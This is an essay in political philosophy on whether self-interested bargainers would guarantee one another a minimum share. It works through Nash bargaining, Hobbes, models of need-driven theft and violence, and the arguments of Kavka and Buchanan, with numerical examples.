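# Contractarian arguments for a guaranteed minimum share in bargaining

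## Bargaining under the threat of violence

Social contract theory justifies moral and political rules by asking what people would agree to. Some theorists argue that when people divide goods among themselves, a party whose share does not cover its basic needs has reason to take what it lacks by force. If they are right, agents who want lasting peace have a motive to guarantee one another a minimum share and let bargaining power settle only the rest. The argument is meant to justify a minimum for everyone to agents who care only about their own ends, solely on the ground that it keeps the peace. Whether it succeeds depends on what such agents want, how strong they are and what they expect from a fight.

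### Contractarianism and contractualism

The argument belongs to contractarianism, the view that self-interested agents can justify moral or political rules by agreeing to them, with no prior moral commitment. In *Morals From Rationality Alone?*, Messina and Wiens (2020) say that a principle passes the contractarian test if rational individuals, consulting only their private interests, would accept its restraints rather than let their conflicts continue. In *Contractarianism*, Moehler, the main contemporary defender of the guaranteed minimum, traces the view to Plato's *Republic*, where Glaucon describes morality as a compromise. Everyone would most like to wrong others without being punished, and would least like to be wronged without redress. Since hardly anyone is strong enough to dominate everybody else, people settle for rules that forbid both. Thomas Hobbes gave the view its modern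 form in the seventeenth century. His agents want to survive and live comfortably, and they are close enough in strength that the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or with allies.

Contractualists such as John Rawls and T. M. Scanlon, unlike contractarians, assume that the parties already regard one another as moral equals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, both kinds of theorist accept that people want to justify themselves to others, but contractarians treat this wish as strategic, because a good justification gets other people to cooperate, while contractualists treat it as part of being a moral agent. A contractualist can therefore argue directly for a guaranteed minimum, because someone who sees a starving neighbour as an equal could hardly justify to her a rule that lets her starve while there is enough for both. A contractarian cannot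 assume that the parties see each other as equals, and so must show that whatever protects the weaker party also benefits the stronger party, as the stronger party judges it.

The handicap has a purpose, because Moehler reserves the contractarian argument for conflicts in which shared conventions, dialogue and appeal to an arbitrator have all failed and the parties are ready to use violence. They may no longer share an idea of fairness to appeal to, but they may all still want peace.

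Philosophers disagree about how austere the premises of a contractarian argument must be. David Gauthier, whose *Morals by Agreement* (1986) set the terms of the modern debate, claimed to derive morality from the non-moral premises of rational choice. Messina and Wiens hold Moehler to a similar standard, on which a rational agent simply maximises its expected utility given what it believes others will do. In *Contractarianism*, Moehler replies that no contractarian could derive moral conclusions from rational choice theory alone. He argues that the theorist may also assume facts about human nature, the conditions of cooperation and the interests agents have under those conditions, so long as none of these assumptions is a moral ideal in disguise. This matters for basic needs because the standard theory of rationality contains no special concern for food or shelter, so a theorist who wants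 those needs to count has to add an assumption about them.

### The bargaining problem

In *The Bargaining Problem*, the mathematician John Nash (1950) gave the problem of dividing goods its standard form. He considered two people who can collaborate for mutual benefit in more than one way, and asked how much each should expect to get. His model consists of a set of possible agreements and a disagreement point. Each agreement is recorded as a pair of utilities, which are numbers expressing how strongly each person prefers that outcome. The disagreement point is what each person gets if they reach no agreement.

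Nash first treated the case in which neither person could affect the other's welfare without the other's consent. If they disagreed, both walked away, as a buyer and seller do. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash 1953) extended the theory to situations in which threats play a role. If the alternative to agreement is war, the disagreement point is what each party expects to get from fighting.

Messina and Wiens model this simply. Let V be the total amount of goods to divide and c the amount that fighting would destroy. After a war, V − c remains, and each party's disagreement payoff is the share of it that the party holds. The two disagreement payoffs therefore add up to V − c, and the cooperative surplus, meaning what peace makes available beyond that sum, is c. Peace in this model only preserves what war would have destroyed. Moehler objects that this leaves out the further gains of a long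 peace, during which people accumulate resources. The objection is fair, but the simple model is enough to set up the problem.

Many contractarians would refuse to let the parties bargain from a war payoff. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* explains that the first rule of a social contract is usually that nobody may use force or fraud to obtain agreement. The rule is prudential, because a party that signs under threat of violence is no more secure than before. Gauthier accordingly starts the bargaining from holdings that no one acquired by making others worse off. Rawls had a different objection, that unconstrained bargaining yields only the principle "to each according to his threat advantage". The argument for a guaranteed minimum has a harder task, because it allows threats without restriction and tries to derive protection for the weak from them.

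### The Nash bargaining solution

Nash assumed two highly rational bargainers, equally skilled, each with full knowledge of the other's preferences. He then laid down conditions that any reasonable outcome should meet. The parties do not settle on one agreement when another would make both better off. If the situation looks the same from both sides, both gain the same. If they would choose a certain agreement from a wide range of options, they would still choose it from a narrower range that contains it. Because utility as he defines it has no natural unit, multiplying one person's utilities by a positive constant must also leave the outcome unchanged.

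The only rule that meets all of these conditions is the Nash bargaining solution, which selects the agreement that maximises the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point. The proof starts by rescaling the utilities so that the agreement with the largest product gives each party a gain of 1. No available agreement can then offer gains that sum to more than 2, because some mixture of any such agreement with the first would have a larger product. The available agreements therefore fit inside a symmetrical square that has the point (1, 1) on its edge. If every point in that square were available, the no-waste and symmetry conditions would select (1, 1). Since (1, 1) is among the agreements actually available, the condition about narrower ranges implies that the rule must select it from those too.

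When utility is linear, so that each further unit of goods is worth as much as the last, the rule becomes simple arithmetic. Call the disagreement payoffs d₁ and d₂. The first party's share x must maximise

(x − d₁)(V − x − d₂).

The two factors always add up to the surplus, V − d₁ − d₂, and the product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal. So each party receives its disagreement payoff plus half the surplus:

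first party: d₁ + ½(V − d₁ − d₂)

second party: d₂ + ½(V − d₁ − d₂)

Nash's conditions can be disputed. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, showed that a different set of axioms singles out a different solution. With linear utility, however, every rule that meets the no-waste and symmetry conditions gives the same division, as long as each party's gains are measured from its disagreement payoff.

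### A division of 100 units

An example with invented figures illustrates the difficulty. Two parties have 100 units to divide. If they fight, the stronger expects to end up with 50 and the weaker with 10, so war destroys 40. The Nash solution gives each party half of those 40 units on top of its war payoff, so the stronger gets 70 and the weaker 30. The product of their gains is 20 × 20 = 400, compared with 10 × 30 = 300 for a division of 60 and 40.

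The Nash rule divides the gains from peace equally, so the stronger party, which would finish a war 40 units ahead, also finishes the negotiation 40 units ahead. The settlement therefore preserves the inequality of force. In this sense, Moehler and many others treat the disagreement payoffs as a measure of bargaining power.

Now suppose that each party has a need threshold of 40 units, the amount it needs to survive and meet its basic needs. The two thresholds add up to 80, so there is enough for both. The stronger party gets 30 units more than its threshold. The weaker party gets three times what it could expect from war, but is still 10 units short of its threshold.

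The formula cannot account for that shortfall. Messina and Wiens assume linear utility to keep their model simple, but this implies that a party values moving from 39 units to 40 no more than moving from 89 to 90. That is a strange assumption about an agent that cannot live on 39. So far, the example uses need only to judge the result after the bargaining is over. For need to matter to the argument, it has to affect what the parties want, and through that what they are prepared to do.

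### Two kinds of minimum

"A guaranteed minimum" can mean two things. One is an outcome minimum, which guarantees that no party ends below the need threshold, however the bargaining goes. In the example, any division from 60 and 40 to 40 and 60 satisfies it. The stronger party does best at 60 and 40, where it gets 10 units less than in the Nash division.

A starting-point minimum guarantees that each party enters bargaining at or above the need threshold. The parties then bargain over what is left, so the weaker one also shares in the gains beyond bare need. On the most direct calculation, the weaker party's starting point rises from 10 to 40 while the stronger party's stays at 50. They split the remaining 10 units equally, so the stronger party ends with 55 and the weaker with 45.

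| | Stronger party | Weaker party |
|---|---|---|
| War (expected) | 50 | 10 |
| Nash division | 70 | 30 |
| Outcome minimum, at its cheapest | 60 | 40 |
| Starting-point minimum, direct calculation | 55 | 45 |

The two guarantees differ more when needs are modest. With a threshold of 25, the ordinary Nash share of 30 already covers the weaker party's needs, so an outcome minimum changes nothing. A starting-point minimum would still raise that party's starting point from 10 to 25, and the division would move to 62.5 for the stronger party and 37.5 for the weaker. The raised starting point is a stipulation, because the weaker party would still get only 10 units from fighting if talks collapsed.

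Moehler defends the starting-point version and builds it into an amended Nash solution, provided that the goods in dispute suffice. He distinguishes two benefits of a social contract, safety from violent death and a share in the wealth that peace lets people build up. An outcome minimum secures the first benefit but could leave the weakest members of a society permanently at subsistence, with no share in the second, and Moehler thinks prudent agents would not agree to a contract with that risk. Messina and Wiens answer that a party whose needs the ordinary Nash division already meets has no reason to start a war over its starting point. They seem to be right about this, at least if the argument rests entirely on need, since hunger might explain why a party fights to get from 30 to 40, but the party would need some other motive to fight for an increase from 40 to 45. The size of the stronger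 party's loss is also in dispute, since it is far more than 15 units under Messina and Wiens's reconstruction of Moehler's adjustment.

### Three claims to establish

Either version of the guarantee depends on three claims, and the example shows why none of them is trivial.

The weaker party's need must give it a reason to fight. Messina and Wiens point out that the Nash division leaves each party with more than it expects from war whenever there is a surplus to share. By fighting, the weaker party would give up a certain 30 units for an expected 10. That makes sense only if war offers something that a peaceful 30 cannot, presumably some chance of ending up with 40 or more.

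The argument also requires that the other parties do better by guaranteeing the minimum than by refusing it. If refusal really means war, a stronger party that concedes the smallest outcome minimum keeps 60 units instead of an expected 50. But this advantage is small, and a stronger party that expected 65 units from war would rather fight than accept 60, whatever the weaker party needed. If the threat is a bluff, even the stronger party in the example does best by holding out for its 70 units.

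Finally, the parties must keep to the guarantee. No outsider enforces it, so the agreement has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party must find it in its own interest to comply at every stage. Each time there are 100 units to divide, the stronger party could gain 10 by returning from the 60–40 split to the old 70–30 split, if the weaker party accepted this. By then, the weaker party may be in a poor position to object. Moehler himself notes that agents give up their right to destructive action when they join the contract, that some may later lack the bargaining power to insist on its terms, and that they may have too much to lose by leaving.

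## Why an agent left short of its needs may fight

### Need and war in *Leviathan*

Moehler builds his theory on the assumptions of Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651), where need already appears as a cause of war. Hobbes begins in chapter 14 with the right of nature, the liberty of each person to use their own power as they see fit to preserve their own life. Where no common authority protects anyone, almost anything might help a person survive, so Hobbes concludes that everyone has a right to everything, even to another person's body. Because this right is only a liberty, it places no duty on anyone else. A starving stranger has a right to take a farmer's grain, and the farmer has an equal right to defend it.

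People can end the resulting war only by giving up most of this liberty together, but Hobbes thinks they cannot give up all of it. Anyone who gives up a right does so for some good to himself, and nobody could gain by promising not to resist someone trying to kill him, so such a promise is void. Hobbes adds that people by nature resist, because resisting only risks death while not resisting makes it certain. Since they exchange rights to secure their lives and the means of preserving them, a person who seemed to sign away the means of living must have misunderstood the words.

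Hobbes generally holds people to bad bargains. A weaker prince who makes a disadvantageous peace out of fear has to keep it, unless some new and just cause of fear arises. By this standard, a treaty that gives the weaker party 30 units out of 100 binds that party if it can live on 30. If it needs 40 to live, accepting the treaty comes close to promising not to save its own life.

Hobbes thinks reason discovers rules for keeping the peace, which he calls laws of nature. The fifth, in chapter 15 of *Leviathan*, tells people to accommodate themselves to one another. Masons throw away a stone that is too hard to shape and takes up more room than it fills, and Hobbes thinks a society may likewise cast out a man who insists on keeping things that are superfluous to him and necessary to others. He expects people to do all they can to get what they need to survive, and he holds that anyone who opposes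 them for the sake of superfluous things is "guilty of the warre that thereupon is to follow".

Under the fifth law, the stronger party in the Nash division would be to blame for a war over the 10 units the weaker party lacks, because the stronger party has units to spare. If there were only 70 units in all, a stronger party that kept 40 would have none to spare, so it would not be to blame even though the weaker party went short. Moehler's minimum likewise applies only when the stronger party has units to spare.

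Hobbes returns to need in chapter 27, where he considers people who already live under a government. If a man in a great famine cannot get food with money or through charity, and takes it by force or stealth, he is "totally Excused". Hobbes argues that no law can oblige a man to abandon his own preservation, and that a man who will die now if he obeys the law, but later if he breaks it, gains time by breaking it. As a remedy, he proposes in chapter 30 that the laws of the commonwealth should provide for people who can no longer support themselves because of an unavoidable accident, so that they do not depend on private charity.

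### Excuse, permission and reason

Three claims about a starving person who takes food are easily confused. The first is that she has an excuse, so others should not blame her. The second is that she has permission, so she does nothing wrong. The third is that she has a prudential reason, meaning that taking the food serves her own ends better than going without.

For Hobbes, excuse and permission are almost the same, because he holds that only something that removes the obligation of the law can totally excuse an act. Most people would separate them, since we can forgive a theft and still think the thief owes the owner something. The prudential claim is independent of both. A starving man may have a perfect excuse for attacking a well-guarded granary, but if he has no hope of success, he has no prudential reason to attack it. Someone can also have a prudential reason without an excuse, as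 a well-fed bandit does when he is sure to get away.

A contractarian needs the prudential claim because a self-interested stronger party cares whether there will be a war, even if it does not care who would be to blame. Moehler accordingly argues that it is not rational for agents to comply with the social contract if they cannot count on the means of survival. He predicts that they will instead take what they need, perhaps at the cost of other people's lives, and so return to the state of nature. This prediction holds only if taking what they need serves them better than the best peaceful alternative, which depends on what they want and on their chances of success.

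### A war with the same average

With linear utility, the weaker party has no reason to give up a certain 30 units for a war that brings it 10 on average. But suppose that average comes from a 1 in 4 chance of 40 units and a 3 in 4 chance of nothing. The stronger party then ends up with either 20 or 60 of the 60 units that survive the fighting, which still averages 50.

Suppose that the weaker party needs at least 40 units to survive and cares only about surviving. If it accepts 30 units, it will certainly die, though perhaps slowly. If it fights, it has a 1 in 4 chance of living. It therefore prefers war, even though war brings it on average only a third of what it would get by accepting. Hobbes's remark about the danger and the certainty of death rests on the same reasoning.

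This depends on the spread of possible outcomes. If war brought the weaker party exactly 10 units every time, it would die whether it fought or not, and its need would give it no reason to fight. So one has to know how likely war is to bring a needy party up to its threshold, not just how many units it expects from war.

These preferences fit Nash's formula without any change to it, since his utilities already reflect people's attitudes to risk. If the weaker party's utility is its chance of survival and the stronger party's utility remains linear, war has a utility of ¼ for the weaker party, and any certain share below 40 has a utility of zero. If the parties can agree only on fixed divisions, the Nash rule selects 60 and 40, which gives the weaker party the smallest share it prefers to war.

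Nash also allowed the parties to agree on a lottery, however, and this changes the result. Let the weaker party receive 40 units with probability q and nothing otherwise. The stronger party then gets 100 − 40q on average, and the rule maximises

(100 − 40q − 50)(q − ¼).

The maximum is at q = ¾. The weaker party receives 30 units on average, as it did with linear utility, but now through a 3 in 4 chance of having enough. Threshold preferences therefore give it a reason to refuse a certain 30 units, but not yet a reason to insist on a guarantee.

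If the weaker party loses the lottery, it faces certain death in peace and a 1 in 4 chance of survival in war, so it has every reason to break the agreement. The lottery is therefore not self-enforcing among such agents. Guaranteeing the weaker party 40 units removes that reason to fight, which seems to be a better argument for a guarantee than the fact that 30 units are too few.

### Preferences around the threshold

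The weaker party in this example has strict threshold preferences, meaning that it regards any share as either enough or worthless. Such preferences are extreme. With 39 units, the party would risk them all for a one-in-a-thousand chance of 40. With 45, it would refuse any bet that might leave it with 39, however small the risk and however large the prize. It would also be indifferent between 45 units and 90, so it would have no reason to bargain for more than it needs.

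De Courson, Frankenhuis and Nettle (2025), in *Poverty is associated with both risk avoidance and risk taking*, use a less extreme assumption, on which utility is an S-shaped function of resources. If x stands for resources measured from the threshold, their function is

U(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) + x/50,

where the term x/50 counts only above the threshold. The curve is nearly flat far below the threshold, because someone who is already destitute has little more to lose. It climbs steeply around the threshold and then rises slowly. Below the threshold an agent has more to win than to lose from an even bet, so it should take risks, and just above the threshold it should avoid them. Their survey of British and French adults gave this pattern only partial support.

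How far an agent is below the threshold also matters, because a modest but certain gain may be enough to reach it. De Courson and colleagues consider a person choosing between a certain sum and an even chance of €800. Someone €400 short can reach the threshold with a certain €400 and has no need to gamble. In their model, people switch to taking risks at around this shortfall.

On this view, whether the weaker party fights depends on how bad it is to fall short. Suppose its utility is its chance of survival, which is zero with no units and 90% with 40. The war lottery then gives it a 22.5% chance. It would fight rather than accept 30 units if they gave it a 20% chance of survival, but it would accept them if they gave it a 30% chance. So an agent with S-shaped preferences goes to war only if having too little is nearly as bad as having nothing. If the shortfall is less serious, the stronger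 party can secure peace by offering less than 40 units.

An agent might also give survival lexical priority, which means that it compares its chances of survival first and considers everything else only to break ties. Below the threshold, this agent fights for any chance of reaching it. Above the threshold, it prefers 90 units to 45, but it would not accept a one-in-a-million risk of death to get the larger amount. These preferences violate Nash's assumption that if someone ranks three outcomes, some lottery between the best and the worst is exactly as good to them as the one in the middle. No lottery between death and 90 units is exactly as good to this agent as a certain 45.

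The table compares how these agents would respond to the war lottery and to a tempting bet just above the threshold.

| Preferences | Holding 30 units, offered the war lottery | Holding 45 units, offered an even chance of 35 or 95 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Refuses | Accepts |
| Strict threshold | Accepts | Refuses |
| S-shaped | Accepts if 30 is nearly as bad as nothing | Refuses if the curve is steep enough |
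| Lexical priority for survival | Accepts | Refuses |

Moehler models a forward-looking agent, *homo prudens*, who wants the greatest possible certainty of lasting peace, which seems close to lexical priority. Real people are less single-minded, since they routinely accept small risks of death for ordinary conveniences. S-shaped utility is probably the most realistic of these assumptions, but it gives the weakest support to a guarantee at exactly the need threshold.

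If the stronger party raises the weaker party's share from 30 to 40 units, it turns an opponent with nothing to lose into one with a great deal to lose, which is a good reason to grant an outcome minimum. Caution just above the threshold also strengthens Messina and Wiens's objection to the starting-point minimum, because a party that already has 40 units would be risking its life to fight for more.

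### A model of desperate theft

The example so far has two parties and a single decision. *Why do inequality and deprivation produce high crime and low trust?* (de Courson and Nettle, 2021) studies a population of agents who must keep their resources above a threshold. Biologists had used the same idea to explain when hungry animals take risks, and de Courson and Nettle applied it to property crime.

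The model has 500 agents, each with a level of resources that changes over time. The desperation threshold is at zero. Agents try to maximise their fitness, which rises in proportion to their resources, but they suffer a fixed penalty in every period they spend below the threshold, however far below it they are.

In each period, an agent chooses one of three actions:

- It can forage alone. This costs 1 unit and returns 1 unit, so the agent neither gains nor risks anything.
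- It can cooperate in a group of five. Each member puts in 1 unit and gets back 1.2, unless somebody in the group steals, in which case a cooperator loses its unit.
- It can join a group and try to steal what the others put in. Two times in three it gets away with 5 units. Otherwise a central authority catches it and takes 10.

Theft therefore brings an average gain of ⅔ × 5 − ⅓ × 10 = 0, which is no better than foraging alone and worse than successful cooperation. After each period, everyone's resources change randomly and move slightly towards the population's average. De Courson and Nettle find the best action for every situation by starting at the last period and working backwards, so each choice takes account of its later consequences.

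Ignoring random changes, an agent with −3 units stays at −3 if it forages alone and reaches −2.8 at best if it cooperates. A successful theft takes it to 2, safely above the threshold, and no other action can get it out of desperation in one step. If the authority catches the agent stealing, it drops to −13, but it would have suffered the penalty for being below the threshold anyway.

De Courson and Nettle find that agents below a critical level, which lies close to the threshold, should always steal, however trustworthy everyone else is. Agents well above the threshold should cooperate if the chance that their group contains no thief is greater than 1/1.2, or about 83%, and otherwise forage alone. Agents in a narrow band between these two levels should forage alone even among trustworthy people, because one theft by somebody else could push them below the threshold.

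Harsher punishment hardly changes what desperate agents do. If the fine doubles to 20 units, a thief loses more than 3 units per theft on average, but stealing is still a desperate agent's best choice. A higher chance of punishment has slightly more effect. When the authority catches nine thieves in ten, agents very close to the threshold do better by gambling on cooperation, but those far below it still do best by stealing. High social mobility deters theft more effectively, because poor agents who can expect their situation to improve anyway have less reason to take a desperate risk.

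If punishment is so light or so rare that theft is profitable on average, the richest agents steal as well as the poorest, because they can afford the fine. Only agents in the middle hold back, since a fine could push them below the threshold. A guaranteed minimum would remove the desperate agents' motive to steal but not the rich agents' motive, so even in this model it would not prevent theft without some deterrent.

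De Courson and Nettle then simulate a population in which all the agents follow these policies. If about a tenth or more of them steal at the start, trust collapses. The better-off stop cooperating and forage alone, so nobody produces a surplus and the desperate stay below the threshold. If fewer steal, cooperation makes the population richer and eventually lifts nearly everyone above the threshold. In one pair of simulations, the agents begin with 5.5 units on average. Trust collapses when the standard deviation is 4, which on a bell curve puts about 8% of agents below zero, but the population grows richer when it is 3, which puts about 3% below zero.

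The most useful result for the contractarian is that better-off agents also lose when some of their neighbours are desperate. They give up the gains from cooperation, so they have a selfish interest in ending that desperation. When de Courson and Nettle reduced inequality partway through a simulation, a population trapped without cooperation recovered. Very harsh punishment could have the opposite effect on a population near the tipping point, because a single fine left an agent so poor that only more theft could lift it out of desperation.

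The model differs from Moehler's argument in that the agents do not bargain, nobody can offer a desperate agent a transfer in exchange for peace, and an outside authority hands out the punishments. The result also depends on the assumption that the penalty below the threshold does not grow with the size of the shortfall. If the penalty grew steeply, punishment would deter desperate agents more, just as a party that can almost live on 30 units has more to lose from a war. De Courson and Nettle acknowledge that their main findings depend on such thresholds and that nobody has shown them to be widespread.

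*Why is violence high and persistent in deprived communities?* (de Courson, Frankenhuis and colleagues, 2023) adds fighting to the earlier model. Agents can steal, submit to thieves or be ready to fight them. A coin toss decides each fight, and the loser suffers lasting harm. Thieves prefer victims who will not fight back, but desperate agents go on stealing almost however many others are ready to fight, even though their chance of success halves if everyone fights back. Agents who have enough then become violent so that thieves will choose someone else.

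This violence may continue long after most of a population's desperate members have recovered, because once nearly everyone is ready to fight, anyone who stops becomes the obvious target. If that is right, a guaranteed minimum may prevent violence when people agree on it before the fighting starts, but may achieve little afterwards.

### Whether the destitute can fight

Starving people are often too weak to fight. Neither model helps answer this objection, because a thief's chances don't depend on its own resources in the 2021 model, and a coin toss decides every fight in the 2023 model. Hobbes would reply that people are still roughly equal in their power to kill, because the weakest can join with others in the same danger. A rule that leaves many people short of their needs gives them a common enemy and motive.

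But killing someone is different from getting and keeping his goods. The weaker party needs 40 units, and it may get none by killing its rival in an ambush. Hobbes's equality gives the strong a reason to fear the weak, but it does not establish that the weak have a 1 in 4 chance, or any other particular chance, of meeting their needs through war.

A party left short of its needs also weakens gradually. Suppose the weaker party has a 1 in 4 chance of winning 40 units if it fights now, but only a 1 in 50 chance after a year on 30 units. With strict threshold preferences it would fight even then, but it does much better to fight at once. The prospect of becoming too weak therefore gives it a reason to attack early, and gives the stronger party a reason to delay or to disarm the weaker party while talks continue.

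The weaker party has 30 units and needs only 10 more, so it could try to steal them instead of going to war. Theft takes less strength than war and might not put the 30 units at risk. This makes it more plausible that need leads to taking, but it weakens the case for a guarantee, because the stronger party would lose the same 10 units by moving from a 70–30 division to a 60–40 one. Unless theft leads to wider fighting or guarding against it takes substantial resources, the stronger party loses nothing by refusing the guarantee and waiting to see whether the theft succeeds.

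### Relative deprivation and grievance

Having less than others, or feeling wronged, may do more to make people fight than lacking what they need. The 2023 model excludes this possibility, because inequality increases violence in it only by pushing more agents below a fixed threshold. If the rich became richer and the poor stayed where they were, violence in the model would not rise. De Courson and colleagues admit that this seems to conflict with several findings, including Wilson and Daly's study of Chicago neighbourhoods, in which median household income did not predict the homicide rate after the researchers controlled for inequality.

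They reply that the threshold may rise as a society becomes richer. In De Courson and Nettle's earlier discussion, the threshold includes what people need to live a life their society regards as normal. If it rises in proportion to median resources, making everyone richer does not change the amount of violence, and only inequality affects it.

Suppose the 100 units become 200, and the parties now divide them 160 to 40. With a fixed threshold of 40, the weaker party still has enough. If its threshold has doubled along with the total, it is 40 units short, and the argument from need applies to it again.

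If people's needs rise with the wealth around them, Moehler's minimum, which he sets at subsistence level, would be too low to keep the peace. Also, if a theorist can raise the threshold of need whenever people who seemed to have enough fight, no conflict could count as evidence against the claim that need causes fighting. The appeal to rising needs is therefore informative only if someone can measure the threshold independently of the fighting.

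People may feel aggrieved for reasons unrelated to whether their share falls below a minimum. Hobbes's eighth law of nature forbids showing hatred or contempt because, he says, most men would rather risk their lives than go without revenge. But his seventh law condemns revenge that aims at no future good as contrary to reason. So on Hobbes's view, a starving person has a good reason to fight, which an insulted person may lack however much they want revenge.

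A stronger party that wants peace has to consider both what the weaker party needs and how it views the division, because either could lead it to attack. If the weaker party regards a 60–40 division as an insult, it may fight even though it has the 40 units it needs. Hobbes observes in his ninth law that people who think themselves equal will make peace only on equal terms. Peace with such people could require closer to 50 units than 40.

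## Earlier arguments: insurance, buying peace and reasons to comply

Someone who has more than enough could have several selfish reasons to agree to a guaranteed minimum for everyone: they might become poor themselves, the poor might fight if nobody offers them a share, or the poor might accept terms they cannot live with and then break them. Philosophers and economists have built arguments for a minimum on each of these. The arguments differ a good deal in how much the parties may know about their own strength.

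### Insurance against disaster

Gregory Kavka gave the insurance argument in *Hobbesian Moral and Political Theory* (1986), which uses modern decision theory to rework Hobbes. Moehler identifies three special assumptions behind the argument and makes none of them himself. The parties do not know which social positions they will hold, they are "disaster avoiders" in a strict sense that Kavka defines, and the minimum they choose concerns only economic welfare.

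Roughly, a disaster avoider chooses whichever option gives it the best chance of escaping every disastrous outcome. Suppose again that two parties are dividing 100 units, that each needs 40, and that neither knows which will be the stronger. They can adopt the ordinary Nash division of 70 and 30, or an outcome minimum that gives 60 and 40. Either rule gives each party 50 units on average, so a party with linear utility would be indifferent between them. A disaster avoider would choose the minimum, because the Nash division gives it an even chance of falling short of its needs and the minimum gives it no such chance.

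The guarantee doesn't lower the average share in this case, so even a slightly cautious party would choose it. The parties' attitude to disaster matters more when the guarantee shrinks the total. Suppose that running it, or the idleness it encourages, reduces the total to 85 units, which the parties divide 45 to 40. The average share falls from 50 to 42.5, and a mildly cautious party might now refuse the guarantee. A disaster avoider would still accept it, unless the total fell below 80 and the parties could no longer both have enough.

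Below that point, the same rule can lead to unequal shares, which is an uncomfortable result. If there are only 70 units, equal shares of 35 leave both parties short, while a division of 60 and 10 saves one of them. A disaster avoider who does not know which party it will be prefers 60 and 10, because an even chance of having enough is better than none. The more familiar maximin rule, which selects the option with the best worst outcome, would select 35 each, and would select 50–50 over 60–40 when there are 100 units. Disaster avoidance therefore explains better than maximin why a guarantee should stop at what people need, but it guarantees nobody enough when there is too little for everyone.

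If the parties know their positions, most of the argument fails. The stronger party knows that it will get 70 units without the guarantee, so it would lose 10 units by agreeing to it and gain no protection. The weaker party still wants the guarantee but can only offer not to fight in return.

That offer may be worth something to the stronger party. In the war lottery described earlier, it had a 1 in 4 chance of ending up with only 20 units, which is less than it needs. If refusing the guarantee means war, a stronger party that wants to avoid disaster should give up 10 units to escape that risk. But it would be doing so to avoid war, not to insure itself against becoming poor in peacetime.

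Real people know something about their future, but not everything. If the stronger party has a 1 in 20 chance of later changing places with the weaker one, it now loses 9 units on average under the guarantee, because it loses 10 units nineteen times in twenty and gains 10 once. A strict disaster avoider would still accept the guarantee to remove the 5% risk. A more ordinary person would look for a way to give up less, such as saving part of the 70 units or pooling risks with equally well-placed people. Neither would help anyone who is already poor. This seems the most serious difficulty for the insurance argument, since people insure everybody only if they know too little to insure themselves separately.

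### Buying peace before there is property

In *The Limits of Liberty*, the economist James Buchanan (1975) imagines people without law or property who know how strong they are. They divide their effort between producing goods, guarding them and taking other people's. Each person adjusts this mixture until no further change would benefit him, given what the others are doing. Buchanan's colleague Winston Bush called the result the natural distribution. It may be extremely unequal, but it is stable enough for each person to know roughly what he will end up with and to judge whether an agreement would make him better off. The natural distribution plays the same part in Buchanan's theory as the disagreement point does in Nash's.

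Guarding and stealing use up effort that could have produced something, so everyone can gain if everyone does less of both. Buchanan therefore thinks the most basic contract would be an agreement to disarm. Its terms may be harsh for the weak. If some people are strong enough to seize nearly everything others make, the weak may agree to work for them in exchange for keeping a little more than bare subsistence. Buchanan counts even this slave contract as an agreement from which both sides gain.

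Buchanan shows why a poor producer may refuse a rule that bans stealing and lets each person keep what he produces. In his example, one person can produce a good deal, while the other gets more by stealing than he could by working. The second person would lose under the rule, so he will not accept it unless the first gives him some goods or resources beforehand. The same problem can arise when one person has scruples about stealing and the other has none. After a large enough transfer, both are better off respecting each other's property than they were without property rights.

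Suppose that in the running example, the stronger party would produce 95 of the 100 units and the weaker party 5 if nobody stole or fought. War still gives them 50 and 10, so the weaker party does better in war than in a peace where each keeps what it produces. Any transfer of more than 5 units and less than 45 leaves both better off than war would. The stronger party cannot object that the transfer violates its property rights, because on Buchanan's account it has no such rights until the weaker party agrees to respect them.

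The payment can also take the form of a political rule. Buchanan suggests that a constitution under which progressive income taxes pay for public services could win over someone who expects to earn little. He denies that the poor have an ethical claim on the wealth of the rich before any contract. But they may have one as members of a community whose terms include such taxes, and the rich can expect others to respect their property only under the same terms.

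Buchanan's argument does not tie the transfer to what anyone needs. With linear utility, the weaker party would accept a transfer of 6 units, even though it would starve on the resulting 11. If the parties split the gains from peace equally, as in the ordinary Nash division, the transfer would be 25 units and the weaker party would have 30. It would hold out for 40 only if it had something close to threshold preferences and a real chance of winning enough in a war, and the argument assumes neither.

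### Reopening an old settlement

People usually live under rules they never agreed to, and the balance of strength behind those rules changes over time. Buchanan thinks people judge the rules by what they could expect if everyone negotiated again today, which he calls their renegotiation expectations. When the rules give many people much less than this, more of them will break the law. The community then has to spend more on enforcement or change the terms.

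In Buchanan's two-person example, without law A would have 10 units and B would have 2. Disarmament brings each of them another 5, so they have 15 and 7. Years later, A comes to believe that a new conflict would leave them with 6 units each. A may then agree to a new division of 13 and 9, giving up 2 units to hold the rest more securely.

B already has 7 units and would get only 6 from a conflict, so A has reason to worry about B's threat only if the conflict would lead to a new treaty. If they started again from 6 units each and each gained another 5 by disarming, both would have 11. B might accept a period at 6 units to get from 7 to 11, and A would rather keep 13 than end up with 11. But both must expect a second agreement after the fighting, and B must survive until then, which someone already going hungry may not do.

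In a large society, no single poor person can bring back anarchy. Buchanan supposes instead that the state becomes less willing to punish lawbreakers as the rules move further from what people could get by renegotiating. He extends the example to three people, who would have 10, 2 and 2 units without law and have 15, 7 and 7 under it. If A, the richest, comes to think that a new conflict would leave each of them with 6, A has a reason to make concessions only once A doubts that the state will keep enforcing the old terms.

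Buchanan expects owners of land and other external wealth to make concessions more readily than people who live by their own abilities. Strength and intelligence would still be useful in anarchy, although he notes that a concertmaster's skill might be worthless. A large inheritance would be much harder to keep. He suggests that this partly explains why children of wealthy families often seem more concerned with justice than others. They may be giving up some of their claims to protect the rest, whether or not they see it that way.

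The favoured may also refuse to buy peace. Buchanan concedes that people who control the government may think themselves invulnerable, and that a determined enough government can maintain almost any distribution of rights. He believes such a situation invites breakdown or revolution, but someone who expects to hold out for a lifetime has little reason to care. Lehning, in *Social Contract and Property Rights*, repeats a remark by the political theorist Robert Goodin that this kind of analysis appeals most to the cautious, the paranoid and people with a lot to lose. The stronger party will buy peace from a party that has not yet attacked only if it fits at least one of these descriptions.

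### From threats to the difference principle

Buchanan later tried to derive a much more generous result from similar premises. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls had defended the difference principle, which accepts inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off group. Economists objected that people would choose this principle only if they were extremely averse to risk. *A Hobbesian Interpretation of the Rawlsian Difference Principle* (1976) offers a reading of Rawls that does not need that assumption.

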